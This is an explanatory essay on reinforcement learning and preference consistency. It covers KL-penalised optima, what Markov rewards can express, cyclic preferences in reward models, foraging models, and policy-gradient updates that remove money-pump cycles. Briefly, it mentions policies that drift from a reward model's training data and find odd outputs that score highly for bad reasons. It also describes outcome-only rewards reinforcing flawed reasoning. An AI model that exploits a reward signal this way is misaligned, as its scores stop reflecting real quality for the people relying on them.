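Here β is a positive number that the developer chooses. The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares each trajectory's probability under the new policy with its probability under the reference policy. It is the average, over the trajectories that the new policy produces, of the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one. It is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows as the new policy concentrates on trajectories that the reference policy rarely produced.

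In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) explains that the penalty is needed when the reward comes from a model trained on human judgements because such a model is reliable only for text like its training data. A policy that strays too far finds odd outputs that score highly for bad reasons.

The best policy under the penalty has a simple formula. At the optimum, moving a sliver of probability from one trajectory to another can't improve the objective. A sliver of extra probability on a trajectory adds that trajectory's return and costs β times the logarithm of its new-to-old ratio, plus a constant that is the same for every trajectory. So the return minus β times this logarithm must be equal across all trajectories. Rearranging gives:

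new probability ∝ old probability × exp(return / β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the results must then be scaled to add up to 1. Rawat describes a Bayesian interpretation, in which the reference policy is a prior belief about good answers and the reward is the evidence.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers. The reference policy is four times as likely to give the worse answer, and the better answer's reward is 0.5 higher. At β = 0.5, the better answer's probability relative to the worse one's grows by a factor of exp(1), or about 2.7. At β = 0.1, it grows by a factor of exp(5), or about 148.

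| Policy | Odds | Share of worse answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 4 to 1 for the worse answer | 80% |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | about 1.5 to 1 for the worse answer | 60% |
| Optimum at β = 0.1 | about 37 to 1 for the better answer | 3% |

The two answers become equally likely at a β of about 0.36. With a stronger penalty, even a fully optimized policy gives the worse answer most of the time.

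Ortega and colleagues derive the same formula as a model of an agent that lacks the resources to examine every option. They show that a simple search procedure produces exactly these probabilities. The agent draws an option according to its prior habits, keeps it with a probability that depends on how far the option's utility is below the best, and otherwise draws again. In the example with β = 0.5, the agent always keeps the better answer and keeps the worse one 37% of the time. It draws the worse one four times as often, so the odds are about 1.5 to 1 that it ends up with the worse answer.

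With the penalty, the objective is no longer linear in the probabilities, and its ranking of policies violates the independence axiom. Suppose the reference policy gives answer X half the time and answer Y half the time, and both answers earn 1. At β = 0.1, a policy that always gives X or always gives Y scores about 0.93, while the reference policy's even mixture scores 1. An expected-utility maximiser that is indifferent between X and Y is also indifferent between either of them and any mixture, so no utility function over answers can produce this ranking.

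The penalty can also preserve a cycle that lowers reward. Suppose each prompt offers two of the items X, Y and Z, worth 1, 0.75 and 0.5. The reference policy takes X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, each at odds of 4 to 1. At β = 0.5, the best policy takes X over Y and Y over Z at about 6.6 to 1, but still takes Z over X at about 1.5 to 1, so the cycle remains. At β = 0.1, it takes X over Z at about 37 to 1 and the cycle is gone. In general, the best policy still favors the worse of two options if the gap in return is smaller than β times the natural logarithm of the reference odds in its favor. For odds of 4 to 1, that threshold is about 0.69 at β = 0.5 and about 0.14 at β = 0.1.

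The penalised optimum reveals more than the unpenalised one in one respect. It gives some probability to every trajectory that the reference policy could produce, so someone who knows both policies can calculate differences in return from the ratios of their probabilities. Rawat does this for an engine that an operator can keep or replace, at low or high mileage, with β at 0.5. Keeping the engine earns 1 at low mileage and 0.2 at high mileage, and replacing it earns −0.5 at either. The recovered rewards preserve the gap between keeping and replacing, which is 1.5 at low mileage and 0.7 at high mileage. But they put keeping at 0.24 at low mileage and 0.30 at high mileage, although keeping originally earned more at low mileage. Like two prompts with separate graders, the two mileages are never alternatives to each other, so the policy contains no information about which is better.

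### What a reward for each step can express

An outcome reward can depend on everything in the trajectory. Much of reinforcement learning instead uses a Markov reward, a number for each step that depends only on the current situation and action. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that maximising the expected sum of these numbers can capture anything we mean by a goal. Researchers have since worked out which preferences Markov rewards cannot express.

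Abel and colleagues consider a designer who specifies a task for a learner as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. For each kind of specification, they prove that there are tasks no Markov reward can express. Their main example is a task that requires a different action in each of two states.

A robot walks through two rooms and presses a red or a blue button in each, and Alice wants the two colours to differ. Each button in each room has its own step reward, so there are four. Suppose these rewards make red-then-blue and blue-then-red the best trajectories, each with a total of M. Together these two trajectories use each reward once, so the four rewards add up to 2M. Red-red and blue-blue also use each reward once, so their totals add up to 2M as well. Neither total can be more than M, so both must equal M, and all four trajectories tie. An outcome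 reward avoids the tie by giving 1 only if the colours differ.

Abel and colleagues also checked how common such tasks are in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. They drew random sets of acceptable policies and tested whether some Markov reward made exactly those policies best. In nearly every setting, some of the sets failed the test, and the share that passed fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Because the environments are so small, these shares are weak evidence about practical tasks.

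One of their theorems is relevant to training across many tasks. It shows that a Markov reward may be able to express a task in each of several environments separately, even though no single Markov reward expresses it in all of them. A designer who doesn't know which environment the learner will be in may therefore be unable to write the right reward.

Bowling and colleagues consider preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and over gambles between histories. They state that a Markov reward, with a discount that may vary from step to step, can represent such preferences if and only if they satisfy the four axioms and a fifth, temporal γ-indifference. Under this axiom, putting the same step before two different histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which may depend on the step. The added step can weaken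 or erase the preference but can't reverse it. The button example breaks this axiom because pressing red first makes blue the better second press, and pressing blue first makes red better.

If the reward can depend on the whole history, the extra axiom is unnecessary. The reward for each step is then the change in the utility of the history so far. The expected value of an outcome reward can therefore represent any coherent set of preferences over trajectories, and only coherent ones.

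Some reasonable goals can't be expressed as a single reward number. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that accepting the reward hypothesis restricts designers to goals that leave no two options incomparable. Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy as a pair that a person might find incomparable. A single number can't represent this kind of preferential gap, because it either ranks one option above the other or makes them exactly equal.

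Goals with a limit on an average also fall outside it. For example, a delivery service might want to make as many deliveries as possible while averaging no more than one complaint a day.

- Plan A brings 1 delivery and 1 complaint a day.
- Plan B brings 3 deliveries and 2 complaints, so it breaks the limit, and the service prefers A.
- Staying closed brings no deliveries and no complaints.

Now suppose the service closes on half of all days. With A on the other days, it averages 0.5 deliveries and 0.5 complaints. With B, it averages 1.5 deliveries and 1 complaint, which is within the limit, so it now prefers B. Mixing both plans with the same third option has reversed the preference, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues give a case with the same structure and a related one that violates continuity.

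A Markov reward can also fail to express goals that penalise risk. In one example, the agent receives a random reward of 0 or 1, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If the penalty for variance is large enough, the best policy chooses the opposite of the first reward, so the total is always 1. A policy that sees only its current situation can't do that. Bowling and colleagues attribute the failure to the extra axiom, and note that giving the agent a record of what has happened solves it.

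Other ways of stating a goal can express more than a Markov reward can. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes an environment and a ranking of policies that no Markov reward can produce. A reward machine can produce it, because it adjusts the reward using a simple record of what has happened so far. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that rewards with several numbers per step can characterise any set of deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same situation. Two numbers are enough for the buttons, one counting red presses and the other blue presses, with at least one of each required. Bowling and colleagues point out that going beyond Markov rewards in this way violates at least one of the axioms.

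### Comparisons that no single score fits

No program can check the answer to an open-ended request, such as writing a speech, so developers usually collect human judgements about which of two answers is better and fit a reward model to them. The standard Bradley–Terry model gives each answer a score and uses the gap between two scores to predict how often people prefer one answer to the other. Because each score is a single number, the model can't represent a cycle, in which people usually prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

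Human judgements can form cycles when developers pool them. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give an example in which X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each two-thirds of the time. Three annotators with the same rankings as the three directors on the company board would produce these figures, so each annotator may be consistent. To match a win rate of two-thirds, the winner's score has to exceed the loser's by the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. The three differences around the cycle would then have to add up to 2.08, but for any three scores they add up to zero.

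The best-fitting Bradley–Terry model here gives all three answers the same score, which predicts an even split for every pair. This reward is coherent, but it doesn't reflect which answer the annotators preferred in each pair. A policy trained on it can divide its answers among X, Y and Z in any way and still be optimal.

Dong and colleagues also show that a more detailed reward model can make the problem worse. A less detailed model loses information because it must give the same score to answers it can't distinguish, but distinguishing more answers adds comparisons, some of which may form cycles. In their experiments on synthetic data and three real sets of preferences, total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

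Nash learning from human feedback drops the single score. Rawat describes it and related methods as a game in which two policies each write an answer and the preferred answer wins. A policy is in equilibrium if no rival beats it more than half the time. In the cycle, a policy that always writes X loses two-thirds of the time to one that always writes Z. The equilibrium policy writes each answer a third of the time, as in rock, paper, scissors.

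At any point in training, each answer still has a single score, which is how often it beats the current opponent. Suppose the opponent writes X 60% of the time, and Y and Z 20% each. Then Z wins 57% of its comparisons, X wins 50% and Y wins 43%. Against a fixed opponent, the expected win rate is linear in the policy's probabilities, so the derivation for ordinary returns still applies. The utility function changes whenever the opponent does. Although the comparisons are cyclic, the resulting policy randomises and doesn't itself choose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X.

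Umer and colleagues train against a general preference model, which can represent cycles directly. The model assigns each answer a position in several two-dimensional planes, and the comparison between two answers in each plane depends on the angle between them. If three answers point to 12, 4 and 8 o'clock in one plane, each beats the answer four hours ahead of it, so 12 beats 4, 4 beats 8, and 8 beats 12. Umer and colleagues use three such planes and report that these roughly separate qualities such as helpfulness and factual accuracy.

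Their method, GPRL, has the policy write a group of answers to each prompt. It compares each answer with the rest of its group in every plane, rescales the results plane by plane, and adds them up with weights that depend on the prompt. The sum replaces GRPO's credit for that answer. If a group consists of just the three clock answers in a single plane, each beats one rival and loses to the other by the same margin, so all three get zero credit and the cycle doesn't change the policy.

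Umer and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, and measured how often a judge model preferred its answers to those of GPT-4 Turbo, with a correction for length. GPRL reached 56.5%, and GRPO with a Bradley–Terry reward model of the same size reached 41.9%. This suggests that a single score discards something useful about the quality of answers. The experiment didn't test whether the trained model chooses consistently among options. Rawat surveyed the objectives that drop transitivity and found no study that had run the standard consistency tests of economics on the resulting policies.

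## When the highest-reward policy chooses inconsistently

A policy can choose in a cycle and still earn the highest return if the cycle loses no reward. In some environments, a cycle earns more than any fixed ranking of the options could. Behavioural ecologists worked out several such cases while asking whether natural selection should produce animals with consistent preferences, a question similar to whether training gives a policy consistent preferences.

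### Options that carry information about the future

In *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization*, Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007) found that the decision strategy with the highest fitness can violate transitivity. An option that an animal doesn't choose can still affect what it chooses, because the animal could fall back on that option after a run of bad luck.

A small invented case shows how. An animal's reserves last two days, and it survives only if it finds food on one of them. It makes one trip a day, and once it has eaten it stays safely hidden. Two of these three places are within reach, the same two on both days:

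- The thicket has no predators, but the animal finds food there on only 20% of trips.
- In the meadow, a predator kills the animal on 10% of trips, and it finds food on 80% of the others.
- On the riverbank, a predator kills the animal on 10% of trips, and it always finds food on the others.

If the animal is still hungry on the second day, it goes wherever it is likeliest to eat and survive. The chance is 20% in the thicket, 72% in the meadow and 90% on the riverbank. Suppose the thicket and the riverbank are within reach. An animal that tries the thicket first either eats there (20%) or fails and then succeeds on the riverbank (90% of the remaining 80%), so it survives 92% of the time. Going straight to the riverbank gives 90%. The other pairs work the same way:

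| Within reach | Best first trip | Other first trip |
|---|---|---|
| Thicket and meadow | Meadow, 85% | Thicket, 78% |
| Meadow and riverbank | Riverbank, 90% | Meadow, 88% |
| Thicket and riverbank | Thicket, 92% | Riverbank, 90% |

The animal chooses the meadow over the thicket, the riverbank over the meadow, and the thicket over the riverbank. The thicket is worth trying first only if the animal can fall back on the riverbank.

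*Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (McNamara, Trimmer and Houston, 2014) found that an animal that simply maximises its rate of food gain can have cyclic preferences. According to the University of Bristol's press release, *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection*, the result assumes that the options available now indicate which ones are likely soon, and that at least one option takes a different time to handle (catch and eat) from the others. The university describes the result as more general than earlier work, which relied on changes in the individual's state.

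If the same options were always available, the forager would get food fastest by always taking the item with the most energy per minute of handling. That rule ranks the items in a fixed order, so the forager's choices would not form a cycle. In the 2014 model, however, an option may soon disappear, or a better one may come back.

The following case, again with invented numbers, has both features. A wading bird feeds on a rock that the waves uncover for two minutes at a time. A shrimp gives 5 units of energy and a snail gives 4, and each takes one minute to eat. A mussel gives 7 units but takes both minutes. Shrimps are there in exactly one of the two minutes. Any snails there at the start stay for both minutes. Each time, the bird starts with two of the three foods in view.

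1. It sees shrimps and snails. The shrimps will leave and the snails will stay, so a shrimp and then a snail gives 9 units, while two snails give 8. The bird takes the shrimp.
2. It sees snails and mussels. Shrimps will arrive in the second minute, so a snail and then a shrimp gives 9 units, while a mussel gives 7. The bird takes the snail.
3. It sees shrimps and mussels. The shrimps will leave, and there is no time left to eat a mussel after a shrimp. A shrimp gives 5 units and a mussel gives 7. The bird takes the mussel.

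If the three situations are equally common, the cycle earns about 8.3 units per visit. The best fixed ranking, which is snails, then mussels, then shrimps, earns 8. Outcome training that rewarded energy would therefore favour the cycle.

These results come from models, so they show that a cycle can be optimal but not that this is common. BioEd Online's *Why irrational choices can be rational* reports that the cycles in the 2014 model arise for particular combinations of food values and the probabilities that foods appear or vanish.

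### Consistent over trajectories, inconsistent over items

The standard reply to such cases is that the choices are consistent once an observer includes the context in the description of each outcome. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* (Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik, 2004) gives the example of a woman who prefers lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee just after it, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later. Nobody would call her preferences cyclic, because she is hungry at one point and full at another.

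Schuck-Paim and colleagues tested this explanation on starlings. In earlier animal studies, adding a third, inferior option had changed animals' preference between the other two, which looked irrational. But animals learn about options by eating from them, so a different third option can change how hungry they are. In the first experiment, which had no third option, the birds preferred the larger but slower meal more strongly when they had eaten less. When a third option was present and intake varied with it, the birds showed the same tendency, though the result fell just short of statistical significance. When the researchers equalised intake with extra food, they detected no difference. Each of these last two groups had only six birds, so the failure to detect a difference is weak evidence. The first experiment is more convincing because it shows that hunger alone can shift the preference.

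The reply works for both foraging cases. A bird that sees shrimps and mussels chooses between a shrimp followed by nothing, worth 5 units, and a mussel, worth 7. Its possible trajectories are worth 9, 8, 7 or 5 units, and it always takes the best one available. The cycle appears only if an observer records the first item and ignores what follows. *The non-Independence of superficially-Irrelevant Alternatives*, a forum post about the 2014 paper, similarly argues that someone may prefer A to B when more B is likely to be available later, without preferring A to B in all circumstances.

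Such a bird is also safe from the money pump. If a trader offers to swap food the bird already has, and nothing else will follow, the bird maximises energy by ranking mussel above shrimp above snail. It therefore refuses any swap that would complete a cycle.

Redescribing outcomes can be empty, since any behaviour fits some utility function, but here the energy values are known before anyone watches the bird, and the explanation can be tested. If shrimps that were there at the start stayed for both minutes, the bird should take them over mussels, because two shrimps give 10 units. And if no shrimps arrived later, it should still take snails over mussels, 8 units to 7, so the cycle would disappear.

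*Factors Modulating the Occurrence of the Selective-Value Effect in Tufted Capuchin Monkeys*, a study of decision biases, concludes that "natural selection does not operate under principles of coherence". That is too strong for the foraging models, in which selection for energy or survival ranks whole trajectories coherently and only the choices between items are inconsistent.

When the menu no longer predicts anything, it no longer justifies inconsistent choices. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?*, suggest that some bad decisions are side effects of a rule that performs well overall. Suppose an experimenter gives the wading bird one choice between a snail and a mussel, then ends the session. A bird that follows its old rule takes the snail and loses 3 units. Testing a trained policy on isolated pairs of items could reveal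 the same kind of cycle. Explaining it would require knowing what the menus predicted in training.

### Intransitive choices from a noisy chooser

The foraging cases assume an animal that calculates without error. In *Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making*, Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues (2016) model people whose calculations are noisy. A person considers two options one attribute at a time and keeps a running total for each option. At each attribute, the option with the lower score loses a fraction w of that score, so the lower score counts in full when w is 0 and not at all when w is 1. The researchers call this selective integration.

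Their example has three holidays with the same total:

| Holiday | Weather | Expense | Culture | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 15 | 10 | 45 |
| B | 15 | 10 | 20 | 45 |
| C | 10 | 20 | 15 | 45 |

Suppose w is 1. Against B, A keeps its 20 for weather and 15 for expense, while B keeps only its 20 for culture, so A wins by 35 to 20. B beats C by the same margin, and C beats A. A smaller w narrows the margins, but the cycle remains.

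Tsetsos and colleagues ran four experiments with 93 people in total. Participants watched two streams of bars side by side, one pair at a time, and chose the stream with the higher average. They could earn a £15 bonus for accuracy.

- **Experiment 1 (28 people).** Each trial had nine pairs, at 0.4 seconds per pair. Some trials compared streams with equal averages, built like the holidays so that each stream beat the next in six pairs out of nine. Participants chose the more frequent winner 61% to 63% of the time in each comparison.
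- **Experiment 2 (17 people).** The researchers slowed the bars to one pair per second, and the bias towards frequent winners remained, so haste doesn't explain it.
- **Experiment 3 (27 people).** The bias was stronger with twelve pairs than with six, so a shortage of information doesn't explain it either.
- **Experiment 4 (21 people).** The bars stood for a job candidate's intelligence, motivation and experience. Each participant compared the same three candidates many times, usually 162 times per pair. Eleven participants chose in a statistically significant cycle, ten of them in the predicted direction and one in the opposite direction.

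A stricter test gives a lower count. Someone who switches from trial to trial between three consistent rankings, like those of the three company directors, can produce a cycle with a two-thirds majority in each comparison. Only three of the 21 participants cycled more strongly than such switching allows. Tsetsos and colleagues answer that the one obvious cause of switching in their task is a tendency to give later bars more weight. Their simulation of that tendency produced almost no significant cycles. That is a fair answer for this task, but it doesn't change the number of participants who pass the stricter test.

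The equal-average trials had no right answer, so cycles there couldn't gain or lose any money. The claim that the bias pays depends on simulations. In one of them, the two options average 100 and 95, each sample varies around its average with a standard deviation of 10, and the chooser sees twelve pairs of samples. The chooser also has "late" noise, meaning random errors that enter the running totals. The model's equations imply roughly these rates of choosing the better option:

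| Chooser | No late noise | Late noise with a standard deviation of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Counts every score in full (w = 0) | 89% | 75% |
| Halves the lower score (w = 0.5) | 86% | 84% |

Halving the lower score sometimes puts the worse option ahead, which loses about three points when there is no late noise. But halving also widens the average gap between the final totals from 60 to about 200, so late noise is less likely to reverse the result. In the simulations, the best w rises as late noise increases and falls towards zero as the samples become noisier.

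The participants' choices fit this account. In all four experiments, people with higher estimated late noise also discounted the lower score more, with correlations from 0.52 to 0.81. Both estimates came from fitting one model to the same choices, which can create false correlations. Tsetsos and colleagues checked for this with simulated choosers whose noise and discounting were unrelated, and found no correlation. But the correlations among participants don't prove that people discount because of the noise.

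The advantage also disappears if the chooser can amplify both scores. A chooser that tripled every score before adding it would be right about 86% of the time under the same late noise, without any bias or cycles. Tsetsos and colleagues concede that boosting both scores equally might do better if the boost were strong enough, but they set this aside because limits on energy and computation stop brains from amplifying signals indefinitely.

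### Distorted amounts and probabilities

Juechems, Balaguer and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal utility and probability functions for agents with finite computational precision*, apply similar reasoning to gambles. Each gamble pays an amount with some probability and otherwise nothing. An agent earns the most on average by multiplying each gamble's amount by its probability and choosing the gamble with the larger product. The researchers added noise to this comparison and let a simulated agent assign any value from 0 to 1 to each of ten bands of amounts and ten bands of probabilities. Then they searched for the values that earned the most.

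The best values were the true ones without noise, but with noise they followed curves that rise steeply and then flatten. These curves exaggerate differences between small amounts and between small probabilities. This spreads out the products, so noise is less likely to reverse a close comparison.

Juechems and colleagues then recruited 200 people online and analysed the 167 who clearly did better than chance. In one group, the gambles paid out at random, while in the other, participants always received the average payoff of the gamble they chose. In both groups, the distortions that best fitted people's choices were close to the best distortions for people with that much noise.

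It is less clear that noise makes violating the axioms optimal. Many people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. As in the Allais case, this reversal violates independence. The agent that maximised only its average winnings had distortions close to power curves, which raise each number to a fixed power. Exact power curves can't produce the reversal. With the same two payoffs, the agent's choice would depend only on the ratio between the probabilities, which is 5 to 4 in both cases.

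Human probability judgements usually follow a different curve, which overweights small probabilities and underweights large ones. To obtain it, Juechems and colleagues had to add a second aim, avoiding unpredictable outcomes. Their score multiplies a gamble's average payoff by 1 − H, where H is its entropy, a measure of unpredictability that is zero for a sure thing. Even without noise, maximizing this score produces the reversal that violates independence. The certain $3,000 scores 3,000, and the 80% chance of $4,000 scores about 1,600. But in the second pair, the 20% chance of $4,000 scores about 400, and the 25% chance of $3,000 scores about 330.

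### Mistakes that a fuller description can't remove

Some utility function would also fit the cycle in the bar-watching choices if "A chosen over B" and "A chosen over C" counted as different outcomes, but that function isn't the reward. Participants earned their bonus for picking the higher average, and the rival stream made no difference to the payment. When one stream was 6 pixels higher on average, participants picked it less often if it lost most of the individual pairs. Not picking it was a mistake by the standard they were paid for.

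The wading bird's cycle is the best possible behaviour in its environment, whereas selective integration is best only for a chooser with late noise and limited amplification. A chooser without late noise that counted every score in full would be right 89% of the time instead of 84%, and would never prefer one holiday to another with the same total. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning With Limited Cognitive Load* formalises this difference by defining the most utility an agent can achieve if it learns at most R bits of information about its environment. An agent with a small R gets less utility than an unlimited agent would.

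Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski (2018), in *Uncertainty and computational complexity*, argue that such limits are the normal case because maximising subjective expected utility is computationally intractable in most situations, which makes Savage's axioms implausible. Average return still gives a coherent ranking of the policies an agent can carry out, but the top-ranked policy may choose in cycles.

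### Limited capacity in a neural network

None of the experiments above involved a language model, so what follows is inference.

The argument from late noise applies only weakly to language models. A language model does have a kind of late noise, because it samples each token from the probabilities it has computed. But training can widen the differences between those probabilities until chance hardly affects the choice. Brains supposedly lack the resources for this amplification, although a penalty for departing from the reference policy also limits it in models.

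Limited capacity is a more plausible source of cycles. A network has a fixed number of weights and does limited computation for each token, so it may have to use a shortcut on a hard task. Suppose a network should pick the option with the higher total over three attributes, but can detect only which option is higher on each attribute, not by how much. It could pick the option that wins on two or more attributes. If the differences on the three attributes are independent and normally distributed with the same spread, this rule is right about 84% of the time, but it cycles on the three holidays.

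Economists usually apply Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem to voting, but it also covers this shortcut if the attributes take the place of voters. With three or more options, the only rules of this kind that never cycle, and that always pick an option that is best on every attribute, follow one attribute and ignore the others. Such a rule is right about 70% of the time. Under this limit, outcome training would favour the policy that can cycle, which is right about 14 percentage points more often.

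Other limits needn't have this effect. A network that gives each option its own rough score and picks the higher one will make mistakes, but its preferences can't form a cycle. Even very small nervous systems can be consistent about some things. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* reports that a roundworm with about 300 neurons chooses between foods as if it maximised utility, even when the amounts vary. But *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports that, at particular doses of three odours, the same species preferred the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. The paper's title attributes the effect to single sensory neurons. The finding isn't evidence that the cycle helps the worm.

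If limited capacity causes cycles in trained networks, the cycles should become rarer as networks grow, because a larger network has enough capacity to add up the scores. Cycles like the wading bird's should persist at any size, because even a policy with unlimited capacity earns the most reward by choosing that way.

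## How a training update removes a costly inconsistency

A policy that completes the trader's cycle loses coins and gains nothing. If the return counts the coins, outcome training should stop this behavior. The arithmetic of the update determines how quickly the cycling declines and how much of it remains.

### The policy-gradient update

GRPO belongs to a family called policy-gradient methods, which make actions likelier when their trajectory earns more than average. The simplest of them makes this change after each trajectory:

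new θ = old θ + α × (R − b) × [∇ log π(action 1) + ∇ log π(action 2) + …]

- θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, such as the weights of a network.
- α is the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the size of the change.
- R is the trajectory's return and b is a baseline, usually the average return. The difference R − b is the credit that every action in the trajectory receives.
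- π(action 1) is the probability the policy gave to its first action in the situation it faced. ∇ log π(action 1) is the direction in which a change to θ raises the logarithm of that probability fastest.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) derives the rule from the expected return. A trajectory's probability is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out because they don't depend on θ. The algorithm therefore needs no model of the environment, since it runs the policy and records the returns. Subtracting the baseline makes individual updates less noisy without changing the average update.

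### Three offers

Suppose the policy starts each episode with item A, and a trader makes three offers. The trader offers C for A, then B for C, then A for B, and charges 1 coin per trade. If the policy refuses an offer, the trader repeats it. All three items are worth the same, so the return is minus the number of coins paid.

The policy accepts each offer with probability 0.9. Each of the three trades has its own logit, a number x that the policy converts into an acceptance probability p = 1/(1 + e^−x). The gradient of log π with respect to x is 1 − p = 0.1 when the policy accepts and −p = −0.9 when it refuses.

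The policy pays 2.7 coins per episode on average. If it accepts all three offers, its return is −3 and its credit is −0.3, so each logit changes by −0.03 times the learning rate. If it refuses the first offer and accepts the next two, its return is −2 and its credit is +0.7. The logit for trading A for C then changes by −0.56 times the learning rate, since 0.7 × (−0.9 + 0.1) = −0.56.

The expected gradient is the average of such changes over all possible episodes, leaving out the learning rate. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give a formula that avoids listing the episodes:

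expected gradient = expected visits × probability of the action × advantage

The advantage is how much better the action does, on average, than the policy's usual behaviour in that situation. Accepting costs 1 coin, while the policy's usual behaviour costs 0.9 coins on average. Later offers don't affect this difference, because the policy accepts them at the same rate whatever it holds. So the advantage of accepting is −0.1, and each visit contributes 0.9 × (−0.1) = −0.09.

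The expected visits come from counting the ways to reach each offer:

- The policy always faces the offer of C for A once. It faces the offer again with probability 0.1 after one refusal and 0.01 after two, so it expects 1.11 visits.
- It faces the offer of B for C in the second round with probability 0.9. It does so in the third round with probability 0.18, after one acceptance and one refusal in either order. That makes 1.08 visits.
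- It faces the offer of A for B only in the third round, after two acceptances, so it expects 0.81 visits.

Multiplying by −0.09 gives the top row of this table. The other rows each change one thing.

| Set-up | C for A | B for C | A for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | −0.100 | −0.097 | −0.073 |
| The fee doesn't enter the reward | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The offers occur in 1 episode in 1,000 | −0.00010 | −0.00010 | −0.00007 |
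| Acceptance starts at 0.999 | −0.0010 | −0.0010 | −0.0010 |

If the fee doesn't enter the reward, every episode earns the average and nothing gets any credit. The policy keeps paying.

The size of the fee can matter less than the formula suggests, because GRPO divides credits by their spread. If only the fee varies between attempts, a fee of 0.01 produces the same credit as a fee of 1. But if some attempts also fail at a larger task worth 1 while others succeed, most of the spread comes from that task, and a fee of 0.01 changes the credit very little.

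### Why firm habits change slowly

At an acceptance rate of 0.999, training rarely has a refusal to compare with acceptance. About 95% of groups of 16 episodes would contain no refusal, so all 16 returns would be equal and the group would not change the policy.

The slowdown lasts until the policy becomes less likely to accept. For a single offer with a fee of 1, training takes about 76 times as long to lower the probability of acceptance to 0.5 from 0.999 as from 0.9. Training therefore takes longest to remove the inconsistencies that a policy acts on most reliably, even if the fees are the same.

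A third option can slow learning further. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) describes a policy that chooses among rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, with starting probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%. The probability of the 0.9 option rises first because the policy tries it five times as often as the best one. The policy then settles on that option and takes over 7,000 updates to move away from it. Bad options prolong the delay because they lower the average reward, which makes the second-best option look good. This trap doesn't arise when the only options are "accept" and "refuse", though learning is still slow.

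These delays occur with the plain update. Bista describes a common remedy, an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its choices random so that it continues to try refusals. The bonus also shifts the optimum, so the policy will keep paying the fee now and then. Mei and Osband instead shrink the updates from below-average actions, especially rare ones, and prove that this removes the trap when every situation has its own logits. They also construct a case where the proof fails because situations share parameters, as they do in a neural network. However, their method still recovered faster than the plain update in a small image-recognition test.

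### The links that training leaves behind

The three acceptance rates fall at different speeds. Refusing C keeps the policy at A, so as it learns to refuse C, it reaches the other two offers less often. In a rough calculation that follows the expected gradients step by step, by the time the policy accepts C for A only 1% of the time, it still accepts B for C a little over a third of the time and A for B more than three quarters of the time. By then, the gradient on accepting A for B is over 100 times smaller than at the start.

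The cycle is gone because the policy almost never makes the first of its three trades. Its remaining choices fit a ranking with A at the top, although the reward treats the three items as equal. If the policy started an episode with B, it would still usually pay a coin for A.

Mei and colleagues prove that the plain update eventually reaches the best policy, but they assume, among other things, that an episode has some chance of starting in any situation. The trader's episodes always start with A. If some of them started with B or C, the other trades would keep their gradients. The example also gives each trade its own logit, whereas in a network a correction to one trade may change the others.

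### Credit for the whole trajectory

The trader's reward includes every coin it pays, but the usual right-or-wrong reward depends only on the final outcome. Suppose the trader's episode earned 1 if the policy held A at the end and 0 otherwise. The policy could then succeed either by refusing every offer or by accepting all three and paying 3 coins. A policy that accepts each offer with probability 0.9 accepts all three 73% of the time and refuses all three 0.1% of the time. Its expected gradients are now +0.070, +0.073 and +0.073, so training makes it more likely to complete the cycle. A policy that initially accepts only 10% of offers gets a gradient of −0.22 on the trade of A for C and learns to keep A.

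The credit assignment problem is working out which steps deserve credit for an outcome. GRPO gives every token the same credit, so steps that don't contribute to the solution may gain probability, as *InT* (2026) points out, and correct steps that come before a mistake may lose it.

For a step that does not affect success, these errors cancel on average, because the step appears in failures as well as successes. Its expected gradient is zero, so training does not tend to remove it. A contradictory step loses probability only to the extent that it makes success less likely than the policy's usual alternatives, and it gains probability if those alternatives are worse.

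Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, had a language model judge three other models' solutions to maths problems, and it found invalid steps in 20% to 40% of those with correct answers. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model, with right-or-wrong rewards, its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of its correct answers with flawed reasoning stayed at about 30%. When they scored flawed solutions as wrong, accuracy on a contest improved more slowly at first but ended higher. The 30% is approximate because it comes from one model and an automated judge, but the flat trend is what one would expect if sound and flawed solutions with correct answers earn the same reward.

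Qian, Mosallanezhad and colleagues (2026), in *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation*, measured luck more directly. They cut off each solution after 90% of its reasoning and had the model finish it again several times. For short correct solutions to hard problems, as few as 74% of the new endings were correct. Many wrong solutions, meanwhile, could still have ended well. Replacing each reward with the average score of the new endings raised a 30-billion-parameter model from 91.5% to 95.4% on a 2026 mathematics contest, compared with ordinary GRPO. (They reported each method's best checkpoint on the contests themselves, which flatters both.)

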